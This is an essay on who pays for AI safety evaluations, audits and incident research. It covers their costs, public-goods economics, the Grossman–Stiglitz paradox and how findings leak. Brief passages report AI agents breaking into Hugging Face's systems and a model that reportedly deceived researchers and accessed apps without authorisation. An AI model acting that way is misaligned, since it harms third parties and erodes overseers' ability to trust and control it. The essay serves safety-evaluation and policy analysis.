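# Who pays for AI safety information when the findings become public

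## What AI safety information is and what it costs

AI safety information is knowledge about what an AI system can do, how it fails, and whether its developer's safeguards work. The systems that matter most are frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These developers test their own models. Evaluators, who are people and organizations outside the developer, such as government institutes, nonprofits and university groups, also test them. The results are useful to regulators, insurers, business customers, rival developers and anyone a failure could hurt.

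AI safety findings are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Months of work may produce a single sentence, such as that a certain model can break into a company network unaided, and anyone who reads it can use it. That makes it hard to settle who should pay for the work. Standard economic theory predicts that people left to themselves will produce too few goods of this kind. The size of the shortfall in AI depends on what the findings are, what they cost and who gains from them.

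### Three products

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one called The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising intrusions) that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. The evaluator builds the range, gives an AI agent a fixed budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to attack it, and records how far the agent gets. The evaluator then repeats the test with a larger budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range on less than 30 million tokens. If the evaluator runs out of money while the success rate is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

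An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on the company's word. They place the best current practice on the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

In one section of its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section, drawing on additional non-public material that Anthropic provided and on what it had learned in an earlier review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out Anthropic's case step by step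 and concludes that the evidence did not adequately support it. METR (2026) also published an updated version covering changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

That check covered one argument in one document, and a wider assessment needs far more access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR worked with four developers' most capable internal models and with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges among the evidence on capabilities alone. One METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic.

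Incident research means collecting, investigating and explaining cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate, and restricted the job to certain dates, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with the company, obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the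 investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and spot-checked the results. OpenAI supplied more data after each of the first two drafts and had the right to redact non-public details before publication.

Even so, the investigation fell well short of what METR thinks such work requires. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and the question of how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would let outsiders run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar cases. The most thorough inquiries would also retrain models with parts of the data removed, to see which part caused the behaviour.

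### What the work costs

The best public accounts of evaluation costs cover ordinary capability benchmarks, such as those in coding or science, rather than dangerous-capability tests. But both work in much the same way, with an agent attempting a list of tasks and someone paying for the computing.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than two dollars a run. Each model attempted each benchmark only once, but agents' results vary between attempts. On one customer-service benchmark, performance can drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% if the agent has to succeed on all eight attempts. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a survey of these costs from April 2026, estimates that running the same leaderboard with eight repeats would cost roughly $320,000.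 The survey also covers PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each attempt at a paper costs about $400 in model fees and another $66 to grade, so one agent's pass through the full set costs about $9,500. Eight passes cost more than $75,000.

On older benchmarks, where a model answers fixed questions, evaluators could cut over 99% of the computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best known shortcuts reduce computing by only a factor of two to three and a half.

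Newer figures suggest that testing the strongest models is still expensive. *EarthVerse* (2026), an earth-science benchmark from August, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $2,502 on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which got a respectable score. Running nine agent set-ups through *Video2World* (2026), a coding benchmark from October, took about $9,700 in model fees and 1,044 hours of agent time, and two expensive Anthropic models accounted for some 63% of the total. A business choosing a model can settle for the $44 one, but a safety evaluator mostly can't, because the evaluator needs to know what the strongest model can do.

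These figures all cover only the final run, which often costs less than the rest of the work. *DISCERN* (2026), another science benchmark, is unusually explicit about what its token counts leave out. The counts for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 work out to about 800 yuan (a little over $100) for 203 tasks, excluding the calls to reviewers, the preliminary checks and every attempt that a later one replaced.

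Expert time is a bigger omission. METR's RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with people on research engineering tasks, costs between $140 and $840 in computing to run once. To interpret the scores, METR needed a human baseline, which took 71 attempts by experts of up to eight hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, the experts' time could cost more than $50,000.

Salaries are another cost. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on standards for frontier audits, set out to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $39,000 per employee per month, including all operating costs, or roughly what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's entire sweep cost.

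Access also takes time. In August 2026, AVERI and Google tried a testing method that hid the questions from Google and the model's inner workings from the evaluator. Google DeepMind (2026) names four partner organisations for the project. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing. The main burden was the human effort spent on legal agreements and code review, according to the account of the technical report in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

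In incident research, however, computing can cost more than staff. METR estimates that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a developer's models), which OpenAI supplied free. The computing cost was high because models had to read a thousand very long transcripts. At AVERI's rate, three people's pay for the four weeks between the first visit and publication would be less than $120,000.

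These figures range from a hundred dollars to several million, so they can't be added up into a single price for "an evaluation". They do show where a budget goes. A university group can afford a single benchmark run, but a credible finding about a frontier model requires repeats, human comparisons, staff and negotiated access, and plausibly costs from several hundred thousand dollars into the millions.

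### Why testing early costs more

Whoever tests for a capability when it first appears pays the most for the answer. This follows from two trends that Ben Cottier presented in a short talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Models perform better when they can use more computing on a task, so a new capability tends to show up first in very expensive runs. The price of any given level of performance then falls by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, according to the data he presented. Suppose a test needs $90,000 of computing when a model first passes it. A year later, the same level of performance would cost $10,000 at the slow end of that range and $100 at the fast end.

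AISI's experiments show why an evaluator can't simply start with a cheaper test. On its cyber tasks, the computing an agent needs rises with the time a skilled human would take, from millions of tokens for an hour-long task to billions for a week-long one. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the worrying ones. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably handle tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours. Testing only with the smaller budget would have missed most of this capability and produced a reassuring report.

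Cottier's range is very wide, and he says it is unclear whether prices will keep falling at that rate. Progress is also uneven. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Waiting for a test to get cheaper also makes the finding less valuable, since much of the value of an early test is the warning it gives. By the time a test costs $100, attackers can get the capability for about the same price. Cottier guesses that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

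But if someone else will test this year and publish the results, anyone with a tight budget has good reason to wait rather than pay for their own tests.

### Public goods and Samuelson's condition

Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not diminish it and nobody can keep non-payers from using it. Street lighting is a common example. A good is excludable if its owner can withhold it from people who do not pay, as a cinema can with a film screening. Free riding is using a good that others paid for without helping to pay.

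A published safety finding closely fits the definition of a public good because anyone can read it, and a thousand regulators can use it without making it less useful to the next one. An unpublished finding doesn't wear out with use either, but its owner can keep outsiders from seeing it, which makes it excludable. After the August test, for example, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and no score for the model became public.

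Keeping results private also costs money, because other people then pay to find out the same thing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist each paying for overlapping tests of the same models, since hardly anyone publishes results detailed enough for the next team to build on.

When is a public good worth producing? For an ordinary good each buyer compares the price with his or her own benefit. Paul Samuelson, in work from 1954, showed that public goods need a different test. Since everyone uses the same unit, the benefits add up, and society should produce the good if the sum of everyone's benefits exceeds its cost:

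b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > C

Here b₁ is the benefit to the first person, n is the number of people, and C is the cost. If the amount of the good can vary, the same reasoning applies to each additional unit, and it is worth adding more until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to everyone combined. For example, another repeat of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs about $40,000. It is worth running if the people who rely on the scores together value the extra precision at more than that, even if none of them individually values it at even $1,000.

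The condition determines whether to produce the good, but not who pays for it. It is also hard to apply, because people have reasons to misreport how much they benefit. They will understate the benefit if their bill depends on what they report, and exaggerate it if they expect others to pay.

In a hypothetical case, a study of a dangerous capability costs $6 million, roughly what AVERI planned to spend in a year. The study is worth $2 million to each of five developers, who could use it to fix their safeguards, and $40 million to the public. The benefits total $50 million, so the study passes Samuelson's test by a wide margin. Yet no developer would fund it alone, since it would spend $6 million to gain $2 million. No member of the public would either, because the public benefit, split equally among 40 million people, is worth only one dollar to each.

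The developers could split the bill. Assume that the study comes out in public whoever pays for it, so that all five benefit.

| Developers who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $6.0 million | −$4.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 2 | $3.0 million | −$1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 3 | $2.0 million | 0 | $2.0 million |
| 4 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
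| 5 | $1.2 million | $0.8 million | none left |

If all five developers pay, each gains $0.8 million. But a developer that doesn't pay while the other four do gains $2 million, so each has a reason not to pay. A developer that doubts whether three others will join also has no reason to start, because three payers would only break even. These sums also leave out the $40 million. If the study had been worth only $1 million to each developer, even a perfect agreement among the five would not have covered its cost, though the $40 million would still have made it well worth doing.

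*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that because AI evaluation is a public good, governments should fund it, as they fund national standards laboratories, through institutes that developers cannot influence. This is one solution, but the theory of public goods implies only that someone has to collect contributions from people who would rather not make them.

### Who pays today

Developers pay for most AI safety information, by testing their own models. The most direct evidence is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from 2026. It examined 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish about their models, and traced every evaluation in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear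 across developers, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance alone could explain.

The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It also counts evaluations, not dollars, so an afternoon's benchmark run counts the same as a month of expert testing, and the 68% does not measure the developers' share of spending. Developers write the system cards themselves, so the study misses work they choose not to cite. It also misses most of what happens after a release, including incident research.

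The balance may also differ by subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, drew on 186 reports by developers and 248 outside sources. It found that developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial. Outsiders can study much of this with public access to a model, but for the most dangerous capabilities they often need data, logs and special access, which the developers hold. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), this is why developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what gets published.

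The outside share will probably grow. In early December 2026 the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire independent auditors and publish summaries of the audits.

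## The Grossman–Stiglitz argument that fully shared information pays no one to collect it

Where no law requires an audit, someone must find it worth paying for findings that others will also use. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed this problem for financial markets in their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. They argued against the efficient-markets view that prices reflect all available information at all times. If prices did, they reasoned, anyone who paid for information would get nothing back, so nobody would pay, and prices would have no information to reflect.

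Their argument doesn't require anyone to publish anything. Traders give their information away just by using it.

### How a price gives information away

In the model, traders can hold two assets. One is safe and simply returns the money put into it. (Grossman and Stiglitz let it pay interest, but leaving that out keeps the algebra short.) The other is risky and pays an amount u per unit, which has two parts:

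u = θ + ε

Theta (θ) is the part of the asset's payoff that research can discover, and epsilon (ε) is the part that nobody can know until the asset pays out. Before trading, anyone can pay c to learn θ. Traders who pay are informed, and the rest see only the asset's price, P.

An informed trader's demand for the risky asset is

(θ − P) / (a × Var(u|θ))

The top of the fraction is the profit the trader expects on each unit. On the bottom, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and Var(u|θ) is the variance of u, or how widely it spreads around its average, for someone who knows θ. This variance is the risk that research can't remove. Uninformed traders follow the same rule, but they use their best guess of u given the price and the larger variance Var(u|P).

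Good news therefore pushes the price up, because the informed traders all want to buy at once. Uninformed traders have watched the market long enough to know this, so they treat a high price as a sign of good news. If nothing else moved the price, they could work out θ exactly. But the supply of the asset, x, also varies at random, and they can't observe it. A high price may mean good news or merely a short supply. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that seeing the price is exactly as informative as seeing

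w = θ − (a × Var(u|θ) / s) × (x − x̄)

where s is the share of traders who pay and x̄ is the average supply. Everything after θ is noise. The noise shrinks when supply varies less, and also when more traders pay, because their combined buying then moves the price more.

### The equilibrium condition

When few traders have paid for research, others can learn little from the price, and research gives a large advantage, so more traders pay for it. As they do, the price becomes more informative, and traders who don't pay can do nearly as well by watching it. The number who pay stops changing when paying and not paying give the same expected utility, economists' measure of how well off someone expects to be.

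Grossman and Stiglitz use the utility function −exp(−aW), where W is the trader's final wealth. Its value is always negative, so multiplying it by a number above one makes the trader worse off, and multiplying it by a number below one makes the trader better off. Paying for research lowers wealth by c, which multiplies utility by exp(ac). Knowing θ, and not just P, lets the trader choose better positions and bear less risk. If all the random quantities follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, this multiplies expected utility by √(Var(u|θ)/Var(u|P)), which is below one because research leaves less uncertainty than the price does. For both kinds of trader to exist side by side, the cost and the benefit must cancel:

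exp(ac) × √(Var(u|θ) / Var(u|P)) = 1

Squaring and rearranging gives Var(u|P) = exp(2ac) × Var(u|θ). The dearer the research, the more ignorance the price has to leave.

If an asset has Var(u) = 4 and Var(u|θ) = 1, research can remove three of the four units of uncertainty. With exp(ac) = 1.5, the condition requires Var(u|P) = 1.5² × 1 = 2.25. The price alone then removes 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 of the three learnable units, or 58%, and only traders who pay for the research remove the other 1.25. If the price removed more, say 2.5 units, Var(u|P) would be 1.5 and the left side of the condition would be about 1.22, below exp(ac). Traders who had paid would be worse off than those who hadn't, and some would stop paying until the price removed only 1.75 units again.

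The amount of noise doesn't appear in the condition and affects only how many traders pay. With a = 1 and Var(x) = 1, about 68% of traders pay in this example. If Var(x) falls to 0.25, only 34% do, and at 0.01 the share is about 7%. The price reveals the same 1.75 units in each case, because when there is less noise, fewer informed traders are needed to make the price equally informative.

### Why there is no equilibrium without noise

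If supply does not vary, so that Var(x) = 0, the price reveals θ completely even when only a few traders pay for information, and Var(u|P) falls to 1. The left side of the condition is then 1.5 × √(1/1) = 1.5, so the traders who paid are worse off than those who only watched the price. Each trader who paid reasons that the price would reveal just as much without their payment, and stops paying.

But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, so Var(u|P) is 4 and the left side is 1.5 × √(1/4) = 0.75. Any trader would then do better by paying. Once one does, the price reveals everything and the reason for paying disappears again, so no share of informed traders, from zero to 100%, is stable.

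The market lacks an equilibrium only when information is neither free nor too expensive, which here means that exp(ac) is between 1 and 2. If c is zero, exp(ac) is 1 and everyone may as well know θ. If exp(ac) is 2 or more, research is too expensive even for a trader who would be the only one to have it, so nobody pays for it, and that is an equilibrium. In the general case, the upper limit is √(Var(u)/Var(u|θ)) instead of 2.

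Adding one more market can also be enough to stop noise from hiding θ. Grossman and Stiglitz consider a second market in which traders bet on whether u will exceed its average. Uninformed traders would then see two prices, and under weak assumptions they could work out θ from the pair.

### What happens as research gets cheaper

The next table uses the same asset, with a = 1 and Var(x) = 1, and lets the cost fall from top to bottom.

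| Value of exp(ac) | Uncertainty the price leaves | Units revealed, out of 3 | Share of traders who pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.75 | 3.06 | 0.94 | 39% |
| 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 68% |
| 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 84% |
| 1.32 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 100% |

As research gets cheaper, more traders pay for it and the price becomes more informative. Once exp(ac) falls to about 1.32, every trader is paying, even though research still costs something. All traders then believe the same thing, so nobody has a reason to trade on what they know. Trade dries up, and if running the market costs money, the market may close. Trade also falls when research is very precise, because a few well-informed traders are enough to make the price highly informative and the share who pay falls towards zero.

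### Buyers who know they affect the outcome

The result without noise depends on each informed trader's odd belief that the price would be just as informative if he or she stopped paying for information. This belief is false when nobody else has paid, though it is close to true when thousands of others have.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, studied the opposite case, a single insider who knows what an asset is worth and that buying it will push up the price. The insider's order is mixed with those of people who trade at random. Dealers see only the total and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value, so the insider limits the order to avoid moving the price too much. In a single round of trading, the price reflects only half of the private information, measured by variance. With continuous trading, it reflects all of it by the end of the day, but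 the insider still profits by trading before then.

In the single-round version, the insider's expected profit is half the product of the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) of the asset's value and the random orders. If these are $2 and 1,000 units, the insider expects to make $1,000. If the standard deviation of the random orders falls to 100 units, the expected profit falls to $100, and without random orders it is zero, so the reward still depends on noise. Kyle's model gives the insider the information for free, but an insider who had to buy it would pay at most the expected profit.

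Costly research can survive better when several traders all allow for their effect on the price. Kyle (1989), in *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition*, found that prices in such a market don't become fully informative even as random trading vanishes, because informed traders trade less and less.

One reply removes noise completely. Muendler (2007), in *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, assumes a finite number of investors and a price that reveals everything, so one investor's purchase of information informs the whole market. An earlier draft, Muendler (2005), compares the purchase to pressing a button that broadcasts the news. If nobody else has pressed it, an investor knows that everyone will stay uninformed unless they do. This removes Grossman and Stiglitz's contradiction, and an equilibrium always exists.

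Whether any investor pays for the news depends on what investors can do with it. If they can only move money between the two assets, as in the 1980 model, nobody pays. The news makes the risky asset safer to hold, so investors bid up its price, and the higher price cancels the gain. If investors can also adjust how much they save, one with close to average holdings may pay, and all the others learn the news for free. Some of them would have been better off without it.

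Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, objects that Muendler's investors are inconsistent, because they consider their effect on the price when they decide whether to buy information but ignore that effect when they trade. This is a serious problem for a theory of stock markets, but it matters less for AI, where a developer reading a published report isn't trading against anyone.

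In the newest reply, *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, Breugem (2026) argues that prices reveal everything only because Grossman and Stiglitz chose an exponential utility function. With most other utility functions, the price combines traders' beliefs in a way that loses some of the evidence behind them. Breugem labels the paper preliminary and incomplete.

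Under logarithmic utility, for example, the price of an asset that pays either 0 or 1 is the simple average of the traders' probabilities, if they are equally wealthy and haven't yet learned from the price. If three traders start from even odds, get independent evidence and arrive at 90%, 30% and 30%, the price is 0.50, the same as if all three had stayed at 50%. Pooling the evidence correctly gives a probability of 62% in the first case and 50% in the second, but an observer who sees only the price can't tell the two cases apart. In Breugem's numerical solutions for three groups of traders, some of this information is still missing from the price after the traders have learned from it, so information keeps its value even without noise.

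### From prices to published findings

Of these replies, Muendler's button is the closest match to AI safety, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each knows whether anyone else is likely to fund a given study. The rest of the 1980 model needs more adjustment to fit AI safety.

The distinction between θ, the part of an asset's return that traders can pay to learn, and ε, the part they can't observe in advance, also applies fairly well to AI safety. Testing can show whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack on a given budget, but not what attackers will attempt with it next year.

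Only one party has to pay for a safety finding, however many people use it, whereas in the market every informed trader pays c separately. In the example, 68% of traders pay to learn the same fact. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research has fixed, upfront costs and benefits people who didn't pay for it, and that we should strongly suspect an undersupply of exploratory safety research.

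Publication and imitation spread AI safety findings much as the price spreads information in the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Imitation is the closer match. A rival that sees a developer delay a model or add a safeguard can guess that a test went badly, but the delay might also come from a shortage of chips, which corresponds to random supply in the model. A clear published report has no such noise, so everyone learns what the payer knows, even if only one party paid. This corresponds to the market with Var(x) = 0, where supply isn't random. But someone who pays for a finding can often choose not to publish it, whereas a trader can't use information without moving the price.

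The biggest difference between trading and AI safety is the reward for information. A trader profits from knowing something only if others don't know it. A developer that learns of a flaw in its safeguard can fix it, and the fix prevents just as much harm if every rival has read the same report. It also protects the same sales that the developer would have lost after a public failure. Sharing the finding removes only the payer's advantage over those who didn't pay.

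Other users are much more like traders. An investor who knows that a developer is about to have an expensive accident can sell the developer's shares, and an insurer with the same knowledge can avoid a bad contract. A developer that knows of a flaw in a rival's model may want to win over the rival's customers. Each loses some or all of the reward when the finding becomes common knowledge.

### Which conclusions survive

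In the Grossman–Stiglitz argument, no equilibrium exists when information is fully shared, but one does exist when a few large developers decide whether to fund a study that can't be divided. The earlier $6 million study was worth $2 million to each of five developers, so none of them would fund it alone, and having no study is a stable outcome. If the study were worth $8 million to one of them, that developer would pay for it even if all the results became public, and would come out $2 million ahead while the others benefited for free. Both outcomes are stable, so the problem is an ordinary shortfall of a public good rather than a paradox.

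The weaker claim, that paying brings no advantage over waiting for someone else to pay, still holds, even when research gets cheaper. If the same study costs $1.5 million, any of the five developers would gain $0.5 million by funding it alone. But a developer that waits while another pays gains the full $2 million, so all five have a reason to hold off for a while. In the market, cheaper research also makes more people informed, but it eventually stops trade. AI safety research has no equivalent of that last effect, because a dangerous capability still needs safeguards when everyone knows about it.

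Noise still matters when payers want an edge over others, because investors and insurers will pay only if some of what they learn stays hidden. That secrecy can leave the public less informed. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, extra noise leaves the price equally informative only because many small traders buy enough additional information to offset it exactly. If one evaluator writes a single report and keeps it secret, no one else supplies the missing information.

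Vives's own solution to the paradox suggests that developers will fund findings unprompted when part of the value is specific to each developer. In his model, an asset's value to each trader has a part common to everyone and a part specific to that trader, and the information a trader buys bears on both. Even when the price pools everyone's information efficiently, traders keep buying information as long as their valuations aren't too closely correlated. The paradox returns as the common part comes to dominate.

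A test of one company's safeguards is worth most to that company, while a discovery about how a widely used training method goes wrong is worth about as much to the company's rivals. We would therefore expect developers to spend freely on testing their own safeguards and too little on studying widely used training methods. Most of the evaluations in system cards are internal, which fits this prediction but doesn't prove it, since outsiders often lack the access they would need to run them.

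Safety information may be worth too little for a developer to collect, even if the findings never leak, because many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. A trader, by contrast, bears the losses from his or her own ignorance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* has a formula that covers both causes, in which a private producer of AI tests captures only a fraction α (alpha) of their social value. Society should keep spending until the last dollar adds a dollar of value, but the producer stops when α times the added value equals a dollar. Suppose that spending I million dollars on testing creates 20√I million dollars of value. The best amount for society is then $100 million, but a producer who captures half the value spends $25 million,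 and one who captures a fifth spends $4 million. The exact figures depend on the curve, but spending shrinks gradually as α falls, whereas the market in the Grossman–Stiglitz model breaks down when noise disappears.

The price model also leaves out how rivals react to what they learn. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing verifiable evidence of it. Competitors therefore learn something from the warning about how far the laboratory's research has got, and they may respond by speeding up. More advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, and they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report can bring more warnings while making each one more likely to cause a rival to speed up. A finding can therefore stay secret even after someone has paid for it, so counting only production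 costs understates the problem.

Free sharing can also discourage research that society wants less of, in which case the weaker incentive is a benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers laboratories that immediately publish everything they learn about making models more capable. They all work from the same shared frontier, so none can gain a lead and they stop racing. If they kept some of this research private, they would have a reason to speed up again.

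### News producers whose work others take

Grossman and Stiglitz ended their paper by saying that they had not considered the social benefits of information. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, help to fill that gap with a model in which nobody trades on what they know. In the model, news producers pay for reporting and earn advertising money when people visit them. Search engines, social media and AI assistants pass the news on, and people who read it there don't visit the producer.

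If all the news is true, and with the parameter values that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use to draw their graphs, the flow of new reporting is

I = (1 − d) × v / k

where d is the share of reading time that intermediaries divert, v is the value of new information to readers, and k reflects the cost of producing it. If intermediaries take 40% of the time instead of 20%, producers cut their output by a quarter, for a given v and k.

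That is only the immediate effect. Old news loses its value, so society's stock of information shrinks unless producers keep adding to it. The stock also affects how easy and worthwhile it is to produce more. Reporting is prohibitively expensive when there is very little existing knowledge to build on, but a large stock means the easy stories have already been done. In the numerical example, the stock settles at about 6.2 units when d is 20% and about 5.0 when d is 40%. When d passes roughly 50%, no positive stock is sustainable and it falls to zero, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an information collapse. A gradual loss of readers can therefore shrink the stock moderately for a while and then wipe it out. A large temporary shock can also cause a collapse, because the stock doesn't recover once it is low enough. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose these numbers to draw curves, so the 50%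 threshold isn't an empirical estimate.

Diverting more visits always reduces production and welfare in this model. Passing information on more efficiently has a less certain effect. Each reader gets more out of the existing information, and research may become cheaper, but being first with a story is worth less. If that value falls far enough, people end up knowing less than before, an outcome Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet compare directly to the 1980 paradox.

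They also allow for false news, which costs less to produce. If new information is equally valuable to all readers, their condition for a market with only true news is that the share of readers who can tell true from false, plus the cost of a false story as a fraction of a true one's cost, must exceed one. If false stories cost 30% as much as true ones, more than 70% of readers have to be able to spot them. The original paradox is about how much information people buy, with its quality taken as given. A superficial safety evaluation that looks thorough is also cheaper than a real one, and most readers of system cards would struggle to tell them apart.

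The Grossman–Stiglitz argument applies best to evaluators who depend on readers for income, such as journalists and firms that sell reports. If an AI assistant summarises a report well enough that nobody buys it, the firm loses that income and may not write the next one. The argument applies poorly to a developer that tests its own model, which doesn't need readers, or to a grant-funded nonprofit, which may count every copy as a success. Safety findings go out of date much faster than most knowledge because developers keep replacing the models that the findings describe. An evaluator that loses its income this year leaves behind reports on models that few people will be using in two years.

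## How safety findings leak and when that stops their production

A firm that sells safety findings needs enough customers to pay before everyone else learns them. A leak is any way that people who didn't pay for a finding learn it, including lawful publication, gossip and theft. Leaks can take anywhere from a day to years, and some don't affect whether anyone would have paid for the work.

### Five ways out

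Publication is the simplest way for safety findings to leak. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. At least six software engineers checked each of the 138 problems in the audit, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Any rival that had been reporting scores on the test could read the results the same day and stop using it.

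A company can also reveal a result by acting on it. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Anyone else training a more persistent model got a useful warning for free. An unexplained delay would have told them much less, because the warning came mostly from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, and from OpenAI's statement.

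Rivals may also make the same finding independently. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, neither company could have remained the only one to know about them by keeping its findings secret. Every other capable laboratory also now knows from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find.

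A rival that repeats a test pays for its own work, so it isn't free riding. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an independent reproduction of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $46,000, against about $40,000 for the original. But the option to repeat a test limits what a seller can charge for the result, because a buyer who can reproduce it for $46,000 won't pay, say, $60,000 unless they are in a hurry.

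Findings also spread through people. Documented AI cases are hard to find, partly because the people involved have good reasons to keep quiet, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. Engineers can share know-how without changing jobs. Solving a problem in-house can be slow and expensive, and the people most likely to know the answer often work for a competitor, so engineers have reason to ask them. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) reports that in at least one industry, such people were fairly uniformly willing to share their employers' know-how.

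Finally, the law may require disclosure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency mandates, and notes that developers may respond by window-dressing their disclosures. If a law forces developers to publish results but doesn't force anyone to test, it makes findings harder to sell without replacing the lost income. The Illinois law avoids this problem by requiring both an audit and a published summary, which reveals less than the full report.

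### Free copies, spoiled tests and expired findings

People often treat three different losses as one leak problem. When a finding becomes free, its seller loses income but everyone else gains, so society is better off as long as somebody still pays for the next finding. When test questions get into training data, the test stops working, and everyone who relied on it loses. Secrecy can protect against both of these losses. The third occurs when a developer replaces the model that a finding describes, which makes the finding out of date even if its owner never showed it to anyone.

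Tests can also wear out without any leak, because models outgrow them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* combines this with exposure in a formula for how well a single question separates the strongest models from one another:

d = φ(h − c) × (1 − z)

h is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the strongest models. The function φ (phi) is largest when h and c are equal, since a question that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't reveal any difference between them. z ranges from zero to one and measures how predictable the question has become, either because it appeared in the models' training data or because developers tuned their models to the test.

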